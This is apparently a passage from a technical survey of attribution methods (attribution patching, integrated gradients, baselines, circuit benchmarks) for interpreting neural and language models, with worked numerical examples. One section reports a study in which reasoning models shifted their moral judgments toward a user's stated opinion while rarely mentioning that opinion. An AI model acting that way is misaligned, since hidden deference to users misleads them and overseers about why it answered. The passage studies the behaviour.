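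Every part needs its own run, and there can be a great many parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is the part's activation, a + δ its replacement and M the output, the estimate is

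M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

This is gradient times displacement with the sign reversed, because it measures the change from the present value to the baseline. Some papers track a loss, which falls as performance improves, and this reverses the sign again. A reader therefore has to check a paper's convention before interpreting a sign.

Attribution patching is a first-order estimate, so curvature can give it the wrong sign. For the earlier function 3x − 2x², patching x from 1 to 0 makes δ = −1. The gradient at x = 1 is also −1, so attribution patching predicts that the output will rise by 1, but it falls by 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Here the correction is ½ × (−4) × 1 = −2, which changes the estimate to the correct −1. The paper also proposes a warning score, the size of the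 correction divided by the size of the original estimate, which is 2 here. If higher-order terms are negligible, the first-order estimate can have the wrong sign only when this score is above 1.

The table shows some of their results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is the task of completing factual statements.

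| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | Too slow to run | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | Too slow to run | 48.7 |

In this test, IG moved one head at a time from its old activation to its new one and left the rest of the model unchanged. By completeness, IG along that path must equal the patching effect exactly if it has enough steps, so the errors of about 40% on facts are puzzling. More steps would probably not remove the error, because two different ways of following the curve gave almost the same one. The methods may have integrated something slightly different from what the patch changed.

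This form of IG also takes more compute than patching one head exactly, because it needs ten gradients and patching needs a single forward pass. Patching one head also takes less compute than the second-order correction, so a researcher who distrusts the estimate for a few heads can patch those heads directly.

The warning score helps find those heads. Across 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. In GPT-2, the score also flagged an early-layer head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

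### Integrated gradients for finding circuits

Researchers often use these estimates to find a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. The language model GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its heads and layers to search. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) worried that attribution patching would miss a connection whose gradient happened to be zero on the original text. This always happens with some output measures, such as how far the patched model's predictions diverge from the unpatched model's. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't be lower, so its gradient there is zero for every connection.

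Their solution averages the gradients over blends of the two texts. It blends the numbers that represent each token, because words have no halfway point. A connection's score is the full change in its activation multiplied by the average gradient, typically over five blends. All connections share these runs, so the method takes only about five times as long as attribution patching.

The shortcut loses completeness inside the model because an internal activation may not change linearly when the input does. Suppose an activation h equals α² as the blend α goes from 0 to 1, and the output is h². The output rises by 1. The gradient with respect to h is 2h = 2α², which averages ⅔ over the blend. Multiplying by the change in h, which is 1, gives a score of ⅔ instead of 1. Another version moves the activations in a straight line, which would give the correct score here, but the compute it needs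 grows with the number of layers.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They kept only the selected connections, replaced the activations of the rest with those from the changed text, and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. Circuits from IG did at least as well as those from attribution patching, although circuits from exact patching sometimes did better than both. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) later used the IG method to look for circuits in models at many checkpoints during training.

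Both papers selected connections by the absolute size of their scores. Hanna and colleagues note that selecting the most positive scores would give a circuit that performs better but would leave out parts that lower performance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, therefore uses two measures based on a circuit's faithfulness, which is 0 if the circuit performs like a model with every part patched and 1 if it performs like the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes and rewards finding parts that help performance. The circuit-model distance (CMD) averages how far faithfulness is from 1 and rewards finding any part with a strong effect, whether it helps or hurts performance.

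The benchmark's software ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025). The table gives results for attribution patching and for IG over blended inputs, taken from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Model and task | CPR, patching estimate (higher is better) | CPR, IG | CMD, patching estimate (lower is better) | CMD, IG |
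|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2, names | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1, names | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1, arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1, hard science questions | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

IG had a better CPR than attribution patching in all eleven combinations of model and task. On CMD, it was better in four, worse in three and tied in four. So IG's advantage is consistent when the ranking uses signs and almost disappears when it ignores them. This pattern would appear if attribution patching found the important connections but gave some of them the wrong sign.

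But the benchmark can't confirm that explanation. Like the tests that add and remove pixels, CPR depends only on the order of the signed scores, and a method can get a high CPR without measuring effects accurately. Exact patching gives the correct effect of each connection by definition, yet on the names task in Qwen-2.5 its CPR was 1.21, below IG's 1.63, and its CMD was 0.49, against IG's 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could only run exact patching on fewer examples, or because the effects of changing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of changing many together.

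The 2025 competition on this benchmark produced some direct evidence about signs. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* compared IG scores across ten samples of data and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's connections on the names task had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others, as did 6.5% of Qwen-2.5's on multiple-choice questions. One entry removed connections with unstable signs and made two other changes, and Arad and colleagues reported that its CMD scores were especially strong. A stable sign could still be wrong, because IG could make the same error in every sample.

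### Does saturation matter in today's language models?

The main argument for using IG inside language models is saturation, but researchers disagree about how much it matters there. An attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention among tokens, and the derivative of a softmax approaches zero when one score is much larger than the others. Critics of plain gradients argue that these near-zero gradients hide what a model has learned to do most reliably. Others reply that gradients have worked well on the simple tasks people have tried, and that interpreting the attributions is the harder problem. Neither side could say how often saturation affects current models.

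The error can be large when an attention head attends almost entirely to one of two tokens. If one token's score exceeds the other's by 6, it receives 99.75% of the attention, and the derivative of that share with respect to the gap is 0.0025. A patch that reverses the gap to −6 lowers the share by 0.995, but attribution patching predicts a fall of only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

The estimate is 34 times too small, but its sign is right because increasing the gap always increases the first token's share. Saturation can still give the estimated total effect the wrong sign when a patch affects the output through more than one route. If the same patch also raises the output by 0.2 through another route, and the output otherwise changes by the same amount as the attention share, the true effect is −0.795 but the estimate is +0.17.

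Kramár and colleagues found such errors in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. Many of the parts that attribution patching ranked much too low were queries and keys, the activations that determine how a head divides its attention. Patching them often changed the attention greatly. When the researchers recalculated the softmax exactly and used gradients only for the layers after it, many of the missed parts moved up the ranking.

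They also found misses that occur when effects through different routes in the model partly cancel. Suppose a part raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of +0.1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 20%, the estimate becomes 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. In two of the worst misses, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the size of the total. To reduce these misses, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This finds more of the important parts but discards the sign, which they had ignored from the start to study magnitude.

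Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the later layers rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched part. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of a neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. A check for saturation at the patched part would therefore miss many bad estimates.

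EAP-GP, a method designed to avoid saturated regions, has had mixed results. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared it with IG on two tasks, using an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, and IG did better in every case. On the names task in the ordinary model, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP. However, EAP-GP had no public code at the time, and the researchers' own version used an approximation that may have weakened its performance.

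Saturation therefore causes large errors for some parts of language models, especially queries and keys. Plain gradients still find many of the important connections despite it, as the CMD scores for Llama-3.1 show. However, these experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Matching the attribution to the intervention

An attribution can also disagree with an experiment because it estimates the effect of a different change from the one the experiment makes. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested this on flyvis, a model of the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. The network is small enough to try every intervention. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, and it has 604 adjustable connection strengths, each for the connections from one type of cell to another.

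Dhawan took ten trained versions of the network and measured two behaviours, the response to a moving grating and a reversed response to a grating whose contrast flips. He intervened on each connection in three ways: removing its current, replacing it with its average over other films, or replacing it with the current from the other behaviour. He then compared the effects with the attributions from IG and first-order attribution patching. The table gives the rank correlations for the two behaviours.

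| Intervention assumed by the attribution | Intervention performed | IG | First-order patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Remove | 0.78, 0.61 | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Remove | Replace with average | 0.12, 0.01 | 0.19, 0.06 |
| Replace with average | Replace with average | 0.57, 0.39 | 0.88, 0.86 |
| Remove | Replace with other behaviour | 0.22, −0.06 | 0.28, −0.03 |
| Replace with other behaviour | Replace with other behaviour | 0.64, 0.12 | 0.81, 0.76 |

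When the attribution was calculated for a different intervention from the one performed, its correlation with the measured effects was almost zero. The replacement value acts as a baseline, and changing it can reverse the sign of the effect. For example, if a connection carries a current of 9 now and 10 on average, and the output rises with the current, setting the current to 0 lowers the output but setting it to its average raises the output.

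The mismatch had much less effect on how well the methods found the most important connections. In every row, the chance that a method scored one of the 20 connections with the largest effects above another connection was more than 91%. But on average, only 9 to 13 of a method's 20 highest-scoring connections were among the 20 with the largest effects. Dhawan concludes that these methods can identify important connections under any of the interventions, but that the sizes of the attributions are meaningful only for the intervention that the attribution assumes.

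First-order patching beat IG whenever the intervention matched, probably because IG's path changed all 604 connections together, while each experiment changed only one. Suppose the output is w₁w₂w₃ + 0.5w₄, where each w is the strength of a connection, all strengths are 1, and the baseline is 0. Removing w₁, w₂ or w₃ lowers the output by 1, and removing w₄ lowers it by 0.5. First-order patching gets all four right because the output is linear in each strength when the others stay fixed. IG splits the first term equally among its three connections, giving each ⅓, so it ranks w₄ highest at 0.5.

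Even the true effects of single connections did not identify a working circuit. Dhawan ranked the connections by true effect, kept the highest and removed the rest. The typical network needed 320 of its 604 connections to respond correctly to most of the test films. It also needed 320 when he ranked them by IG, but it needed all 604 when he ranked them by first-order patching, which had estimated the single effects better than IG.

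These results come from one unusual architecture. The reversed response was very weak in six of the ten networks, which makes its effects harder to estimate. Rank correlations and top-20 lists also do not show how many attributions have the wrong sign.

### Steering sparse autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed scored size and direction separately in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its middle layers. They trained two classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell whether a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small network with 32 hidden units. They kept 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

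They then steered and ablated features in GPT-2 itself. Steering increased a feature's activation in proportion to the feature's usual strength, and ablation set the activation to zero. They measured the effect on GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The table shows how well each score predicted the average effect of steering at the last token of a review. The attributions are averages over 2,000 reviews, with the mean of 100 other reviews as the baseline.

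| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small network | Gradient times displacement | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Linear | IG, SHAP and gradient times displacement (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

After correction for multiple tests, IG and SHAP had statistically significant correlations with the size of the effects, but only the linear probe's weights had a significant correlation with their direction. If the scores and effects were normally distributed around zero, a rank correlation of 0.41 would mean that about 64% of the signs were right, and −0.054 would mean about 48%.

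The linear result follows from how the scores are defined. The weight is the probe's gradient. The averaged attribution for feature j is

weight × (average activation in the 2,000 reviews − average activation in the 100 reviews)

Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign is mostly sampling noise. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an activation of 1 in 13% of reviews and 0 in the rest. The 100 baseline reviews might easily include 10 active ones or 16. With the same weight, the averaged attribution is 2 × (0.13 − 0.10) = +0.06 in the first case and 2 × (0.13 − 0.16) = −0.06 in the second.

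This is an extreme case of the cancellation by averaging that also affects loan data. The correlation with size can still survive it. Features with more variable activations tend to have larger differences in brackets, and the steering also made larger changes to features with stronger activations. Some of the correlation with size may therefore come from the scale of the features.

The weight is also a better guide to steering than an attribution relative to the mean, because the effect of steering depends on the slope. Adding to a feature with a positive weight raises the linear probe's output whether the feature is above or below its mean. Ablation agrees with the weight too. These features are never negative, so removing an active one with a positive weight lowers the output. An attribution relative to the mean has the opposite sign to the weight in any review where the feature is inactive.

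The experiment is good evidence against using averaged contributions to decide which way to steer, but it does not fairly compare the gradient with IG in a nonlinear network. The only slope measure for the small network was the norm of each feature's weight vector, which has no sign, so we don't know whether the network's average gradient would have predicted the direction.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also asked whether attributions for a single review do better than averages. They compared SHAP values, which are identical to IG for the linear probe, with the effects of ablation in 100 reviews. The table includes only features that were active in each review, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

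| Probe | What the correlation measures | Attribution for this review | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Small network | Size | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Small network | Direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Attributions for the individual review predicted direction better than averaged attributions in about nine reviews out of ten, but the averages predicted size better for the small network. Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that predicting direction and predicting size are separate abilities that need separate tests. But much of the gap in direction comes from the strongly negative correlations of the averages. Every review used the same averaged scores, so if their signs were wrong by chance, that error would be repeated across all 100 reviews. The attributions for individual reviews were only slightly better than chance, since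 0.144 corresponds to about 55% of signs right.

This result may be weak partly because the attributions explain the probes, while the interventions change GPT-2. A feature may help a probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". The attributions also cover only the last token, whereas these ablations changed every token. The attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the interventions (the sizes from IG and gradient times displacement had a correlation of 0.80), so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

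In a further test, the researchers deleted the only emotional word from a review or added an emotional clause to a neutral one. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. The researchers tested the attributions only on whether they scored features whose activations had changed above features whose activations had not. The chance of this was 79% for additions but 52% for deletions, about the same as guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

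The study covers one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, and its results depend on which features are tested. When the researchers repeated the steering experiment with ten random sets of 20 features, the correlation with direction averaged 0.32 for the linear weights and −0.02 for the averaged attributions, but no individual result was significant after correction.

### Removing edits from reasoning models

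IG did better in an experiment where the attribution and the intervention involved the same output and baseline. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied two models that write out their reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models judged whether a story's author was in the wrong. In some prompts, the user said they thought the author was in the wrong. This changed the models' answers, although the models rarely mentioned this opinion.

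To find where the suggestion acted, the researchers trained a small module that added an edit to the activations at every token, halfway through the model. The edits made the model predict the next token as if the suggestion had been present or absent. The researchers then used IG to divide the improvement in the predictions among the edits, with no edits as the baseline. To check an attribution, they set one edit to zero and reran the remaining layers.

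For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest absolute attributions and five random ones. The median rank correlation between IG attribution and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of the edit alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.53 with the size of the effect, so IG added some information beyond the edit's size. RelP, which replaces the gradient with modified rules for passing scores back through the layers, gave 0.18 and 0.16.

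The choice of edits makes these correlations higher than they would be for typical edits. Suppose a method separated the five important edits from the five random ones but ordered each group at random. If all the important edits had positive attributions and effects, its expected rank correlation would still be 0.76. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses, the correlations were lower. They think the cause was noise among the many edits with small attributions. They kept the signs of the attributions but did not count how often each sign was right.

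The researchers also checked their conclusions without the module. IG had identified the question's tokens and filler such as spaces and line breaks as important. Patching the model's own activations at these tokens removed 16% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens consistently removed less. The result supports IG's selection of tokens, but most of the suggestion's influence remained after the patch.

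## How should a sign and a size be estimated and checked?

Attributions inside language models best predicted the effects of interventions when both used the same change, output and baseline. An analyst can arrange this in advance by first stating the change, then choosing the method, the output and the baseline, in that order. The analyst can then compute the attribution and check it by changing the input directly.

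### The change and the method

The question "Would this applicant's score rise if they earned $5,000 more and nothing else changed?" has a signed answer because it specifies the size and direction of the change and what happens to the other features, whereas "Does income matter?" is too vague to have one.

The simplest way to answer the second question is to run the network twice. Thirty features take only 31 runs, because they share the original run, so there is little reason to estimate the answers from derivatives. Derivatives become useful when there are thousands of features. The gradient then suits questions about small changes, and the analyst can also use it to choose which features to test by rerunning the network. Integrated gradients (IG) suit questions about contributions, and an average of slopes suits questions about the general direction of a feature's effect in a population.

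### The output

A feature can raise a class's logit while lowering its probability, so the analyst has to choose between them before computing anything. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) recommends logits for contributions. Softmax flattens near 0 and 1 and makes each class's probability depend on all the others, whereas the logits are the sums that the network computes. But someone who asks whether their chance of approval would rise is asking about a probability.

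With only two classes, the probability rises whenever the difference between the logits rises, so the gradient and the removal effect each have the same sign on both scales. IG's sign may differ between the scales if the slope changes sign along the path, because converting to a probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the probability changes fastest with the logit difference.

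### The baseline

The gradient needs no baseline, but a contribution does, and moving the baseline past the feature's value reverses the contribution's sign. Hentschel's main example makes this easy to see:

f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

The slope for x₂ is 1 everywhere, so its IG attribution is x₂ − x′₂. If x₂ is 0.3, the attribution is +0.3 with a baseline of 0 and −0.7 with a baseline of 1.

A baseline of zero makes sense when zero means something is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the network's score at the baseline is also close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score itself. If no feature can be negative, as with pixel brightness, a zero baseline also rules out negative displacements, so IG has the same sign as the path-averaged slope.

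This changes once the analyst standardises the features, because zero becomes the mean and many displacements from it are negative. That may partly explain why Bilodeau and colleagues found that IG generally did worse with a baseline of zero, the mean of their rescaled data, than with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum. They add that nobody can know the right baseline for a task in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the network.

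Another problem with the mean is that the network's output at the mean input may differ from its average output. In Hentschel's example, both features follow a standard normal distribution. The output at the mean input (0, 0) is 1, but the average output is 2.

Expected gradients avoid relying on a single baseline by drawing many from the training data. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes, the software picks a random training example x′ʲ and a random point αʲ on the line from it to the input, and repeats this k times:

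EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ʲᵢ) × ∂f(x′ʲ + αʲ(x − x′ʲ))/∂xᵢ

This also reduces the blind spot for features that happen to equal their baseline value.

Hentschel argues that the baseline should depend on the question being asked, and takes the basic question to be why the network made this prediction instead of a neutral one. The neutral prediction is what a forecaster would predict knowing nothing about the case. This is the mean outcome for a regression and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier. For example, if 10% of borrowers default, the neutral log-odds of default are ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

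Many different inputs can produce the neutral prediction, so Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) average IG over the realistic ones. Each training example gets a weight of

exp(−½ × (r/τ)²)

where r is the gap between its prediction and the neutral one, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows. Hentschel suggests setting τ so that about 5% of the examples have a gap smaller than τ. The software then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.

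The table compares three baselines for the input (−0.5, 0.3), where the output is 2.55. The gradients are −3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ in every row.

| Baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | +1.25 | +0.30 | 1.55 |
| Draws from the data (expected gradients) | +0.25 | +0.30 | 0.55 |
| Neutral inputs (CIG) | +0.69 | −0.14 | 0.55 |

CIG gives x₂ a negative attribution because its value of 0.3, though above the average for the data, is below the neutral inputs' average of about 0.44. The neutral average is higher because x₂ often has to be large for the output to reach 2. For instance, it has to be near 1 when x₁ is near its mean of 0. The sign changes for every input with x₂ between 0 and 0.44, about 17% of all inputs. No choice in the table makes the attribution measure a slope instead of a contribution, since x₁ has a positive attribution in every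 row although raising it slightly would lower the output.

Both signs for x₂ are valid, because the two methods make different comparisons. Expected gradients compare the input with a random member of the population, while CIG compare it with inputs that the network scores as neutral. The neutral baseline is a sensible default for explaining unusual predictions, but Hentschel accepts that other questions need other baselines. To explain why a bank rejected someone, Hentschel suggests a comparison with accepted applications, which would tell the applicant more than a comparison with neutral ones.

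Hentschel's tests on real data show why more than one baseline is worth trying. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the average importance of each pixel under expected gradients and CIG had a correlation of 0.989, but the two methods agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of the 540 test images. For a network that predicts house prices, the correlation was 0.996, but the most important feature differed between CIG and the other baselines for 17% to 20% of the houses. These comparisons concern importance, and Hentschel does not count how often the signs differed.

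### Numerical error

Software usually approximates IG with a finite sum, and an approximation error can reverse an attribution's sign. The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output. A large gap means the approximation needs more steps, but individual attributions can be wrong even when the gap is small. If the correct attributions are 0.1 and 0.9 and the software returns −0.1 and 1.1, the gap is zero but the first attribution has the wrong sign.

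Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured these errors by computing IG exactly. Their algorithm finds every point where the path crosses a kink in a ReLU network. The gradient is constant between neighbouring kinks, so the exact integral is the sum of each gradient times the length of its piece of the path. They compared this integral with the usual approximate sum, using enough steps in the sum to pass the completeness check, on three networks that classify small photographs.

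| Network | Average error after passing the check | Steps for 5% error, usual sum | Steps for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Pieces in the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The step counts are averages that leave out images needing more than 1,000 steps. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, usually needed fewer steps but did worse on some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact calculation for small networks, where it often takes a few seconds at most. For larger ones, they suggest using it on a test set to find out how many steps are enough. The exact calculation works for logits but not for probabilities, because softmax is not piecewise linear. The attention layers of language models aren't piecewise linear either, so it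 doesn't work for them.

When the exact calculation is impractical, the analyst can double the number of steps and see how much each attribution changes. If a feature's attribution goes from +0.02 to −0.03, the change of 0.05 is larger than either value, so the sign is unusable at this precision, even if the completeness gap is tiny. An average error of 5% across all attributions doesn't show that every sign is reliable either, because the error can still be larger than the weakest attributions.

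Expected gradients also have random sampling error, so they converge more slowly than IG for the same number of gradients. Their standard error can be estimated as the standard deviation of the k sampled terms divided by √k. If the terms have a standard deviation of 1, 500 samples give a standard error of 0.045. An attribution of 0.05 could easily have the wrong sign, and it would take 1,600 samples to bring it to two standard errors from zero. CIG can need fewer samples because its baselines are more alike. In Hentschel's example, expected gradients needed nearly four times as many baselines as CIG for the same precision, but for the digits the median difference was only 8%.

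### Changing the input directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a network's behaviour by running it on altered inputs. In their experiments, they made 20 copies of an input and changed the same feature by a different amount in each, up to 10% of its range in either direction. If the average output was higher for the copies with larger values of the feature, they recorded that raising the feature raised the output. They treated these answers as the truth when scoring IG and SHAP.

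An average over the copies can hide a peak. For 3x − 2x² at x = 0.75, equal moves up or down in x lower the output equally, so the two averages are equal and, on their own, might suggest that the feature has no effect. A plot of the 20 outputs would show that the output falls in both directions.

They also prove how many runs are enough to detect whether the network responds to a feature at all. The analyst tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and reports a response if the output ever changes. If the network ignores the feature, this test never reports a response by mistake. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, and its slope never exceeds L, the test detects the response with probability

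1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Without the bound on the slope, the output could change and return within a gap too narrow for random values to hit. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect a response 92% of the time. With L = 11, the steepest slope in the earlier example x + 0.01 sin(1000x), detecting one 90% of the time takes 63 runs.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels covered by a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a response more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs, even with L = 1. They present the method as guaranteed to work but don't claim that it is efficient.

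Changing a feature directly and rerunning the network gives the exact output for the altered input, but that input may be unrealistic. Doubling an applicant's income while leaving their tax payments and savings alone creates a person unlike anyone in the training data, and the network's output for that person may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. IG has the same problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that the blended images along its path don't come from the training distribution either. Drawing baselines from real data helps only at the start of the path, since a point halfway between a tenant and a homeowner is still unrealistic.

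The analyst can reduce the problem by keeping changes small or by moving related features together. But if income, tax and savings all rise, the result is the effect of the combined change, and the analyst should not credit it to income alone.

### When to withhold a sign

Sometimes the honest answer is that the sign is unknown or depends on something the question left open. The checks above suggest some rules:

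- If an attribution is smaller than its numerical error, give no sign until a more precise calculation resolves it.
- If reasonable baselines give opposite signs, either name the comparison that the sign refers to or leave the sign out.
- If a small change and a larger one have opposite effects, give the sign for each size of change.
- If retrained networks disagree, make no claim about the data, but keep a sign that direct changes have confirmed for the network in use.

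Agreement among retrained networks on a feature's sign is weaker evidence than it may seem. Five networks would all give the same sign one time in 16 even if each sign were decided by a coin toss. Networks trained on the same data can share an error from that data, so testing a claim about the population also requires training networks on different samples.

A withheld sign does not mean that the feature has no effect.

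### A worked example

The earlier function f = x₁(1 − 1.5x₂) has an output of −0.5 at the input (1, 1). If an analyst wants to know what a small increase in x₁ would do while x₂ stays at 1, the matching method is the gradient of f with respect to x₁, which is −0.5 and needs no baseline. To check this, the analyst can raise x₁ to 1.1, which changes the output to −0.55, and lower it to 0.9, which changes the output to −0.45. Both results match the gradient in sign and size.

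A colleague then asks how much x₁ contributed to the output. That question does need a baseline, and with a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes +0.25 to x₁. The usual sum gives −0.125 with two steps, 0 with three and +0.22 with 25, so using too few steps can give the wrong sign. Checking completeness would reveal the error here, because the two-step attributions add up to −1.25 instead of −0.5. The trapezoidal rule gives exactly 0.25 in a single step because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path.

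The analyst next varies the baseline. If x₁ keeps its baseline of 0 and x₂ has a baseline of b, the attribution to x₁ is

0.25 − 0.75b

With b = 0.5, x₁'s contribution is −0.125. Its sign has changed even though x₁'s value and baseline have not. If the analyst draws b evenly from 0 to 1, a third of the baselines give a positive attribution and two-thirds give a negative one. The average attribution, −0.125, doesn't show that the sign depends on b.

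Setting x₁ to 0 in the actual input raises the output from −0.5 to 0. The slope is negative only when x₂ is above ⅔, so the analyst should include that condition as well. A careful report would read:

When x₂ is 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output by 0.05, and setting x₁ to 0 raises it by 0.5. If x₂ were below ⅔, raising x₁ would increase the output instead. The sign of x₁'s share of the total change depends on the baseline chosen for x₂.

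### Do newer path methods help?

Many recent methods still average gradients but replace IG's straight path with a curved one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) uses a path that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. The method treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns, which the path adds from strongest to weakest. This order is meant to avoid the noisy gradients that fine detail can cause early on the path.

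Kim and colleagues tested Spectral Integrated Gradients on three image datasets with three networks each. They measured the class's probability as they added the highest-ranked pixels (insertion, where higher is better) or removed them (deletion, where lower is better). With one network on ImageNet, the method scored 0.380 for insertion and 0.038 for deletion, compared with 0.256 and 0.097 for IG. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was higher than IG's in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and the highest of ten methods in seven. On text, where the strongest patterns need not carry the main meaning, it did worse than IG in three of four tests at its usual setting.

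Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they do not test signs. Even when signed scores set that order, a method that gets a sign wrong can score better than one that gets it right. For f = x₁(1 − 1.5x₂), a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that moves x₂ first attributes −0.5 to x₁, which equals its removal effect, and 0 to x₂, so it ranks x₂ higher. IG attributes +0.25 to x₁ and −0.75 to x₂, so it ranks x₁ higher. Inserting x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1 before it falls to −0.5, whereas inserting x₂ first leaves it at 0 until the last step. Deleting x₁ first also keeps the output lower than deleting x₂ first. IG's ranking therefore scores better on both tests, although IG has the wrong sign for the effect of removing x₁.

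Kim and colleagues also retrained networks without the highest-ranked pixels and measured how well the attributions located objects. None of these tests checks the sign of an attribution against a known effect, and the researchers say their argument for the path does not guarantee causally faithful attributions.

The curved path can introduce sign errors that IG avoids. For example, an image might have four pixels, with brightness 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row, and a black baseline. The strongest pattern sets every pixel to 1.5. The weaker one then raises the two bright pixels to 2 and lowers the two dim ones to 1. At the method's usual setting, the path completes the first pattern before starting the second, so the dim pixels rise past their final brightness to 1.5 and then fall back to 1.

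Let a be the top left pixel, b the top right one, and the network

f = b × max(0, a − 1.5)

Raising b never lowers the output, and at the input b's gradient and removal effect are both 0.5. But the network responds to b only when a is above 1.5, and by then b is falling along the curved path. Spectral Integrated Gradients therefore gives b an attribution of −0.125, while IG gives it about +0.06. The curved path still satisfies completeness, so the completeness gap would not reveal the error, but running the network with b set to 0 would.
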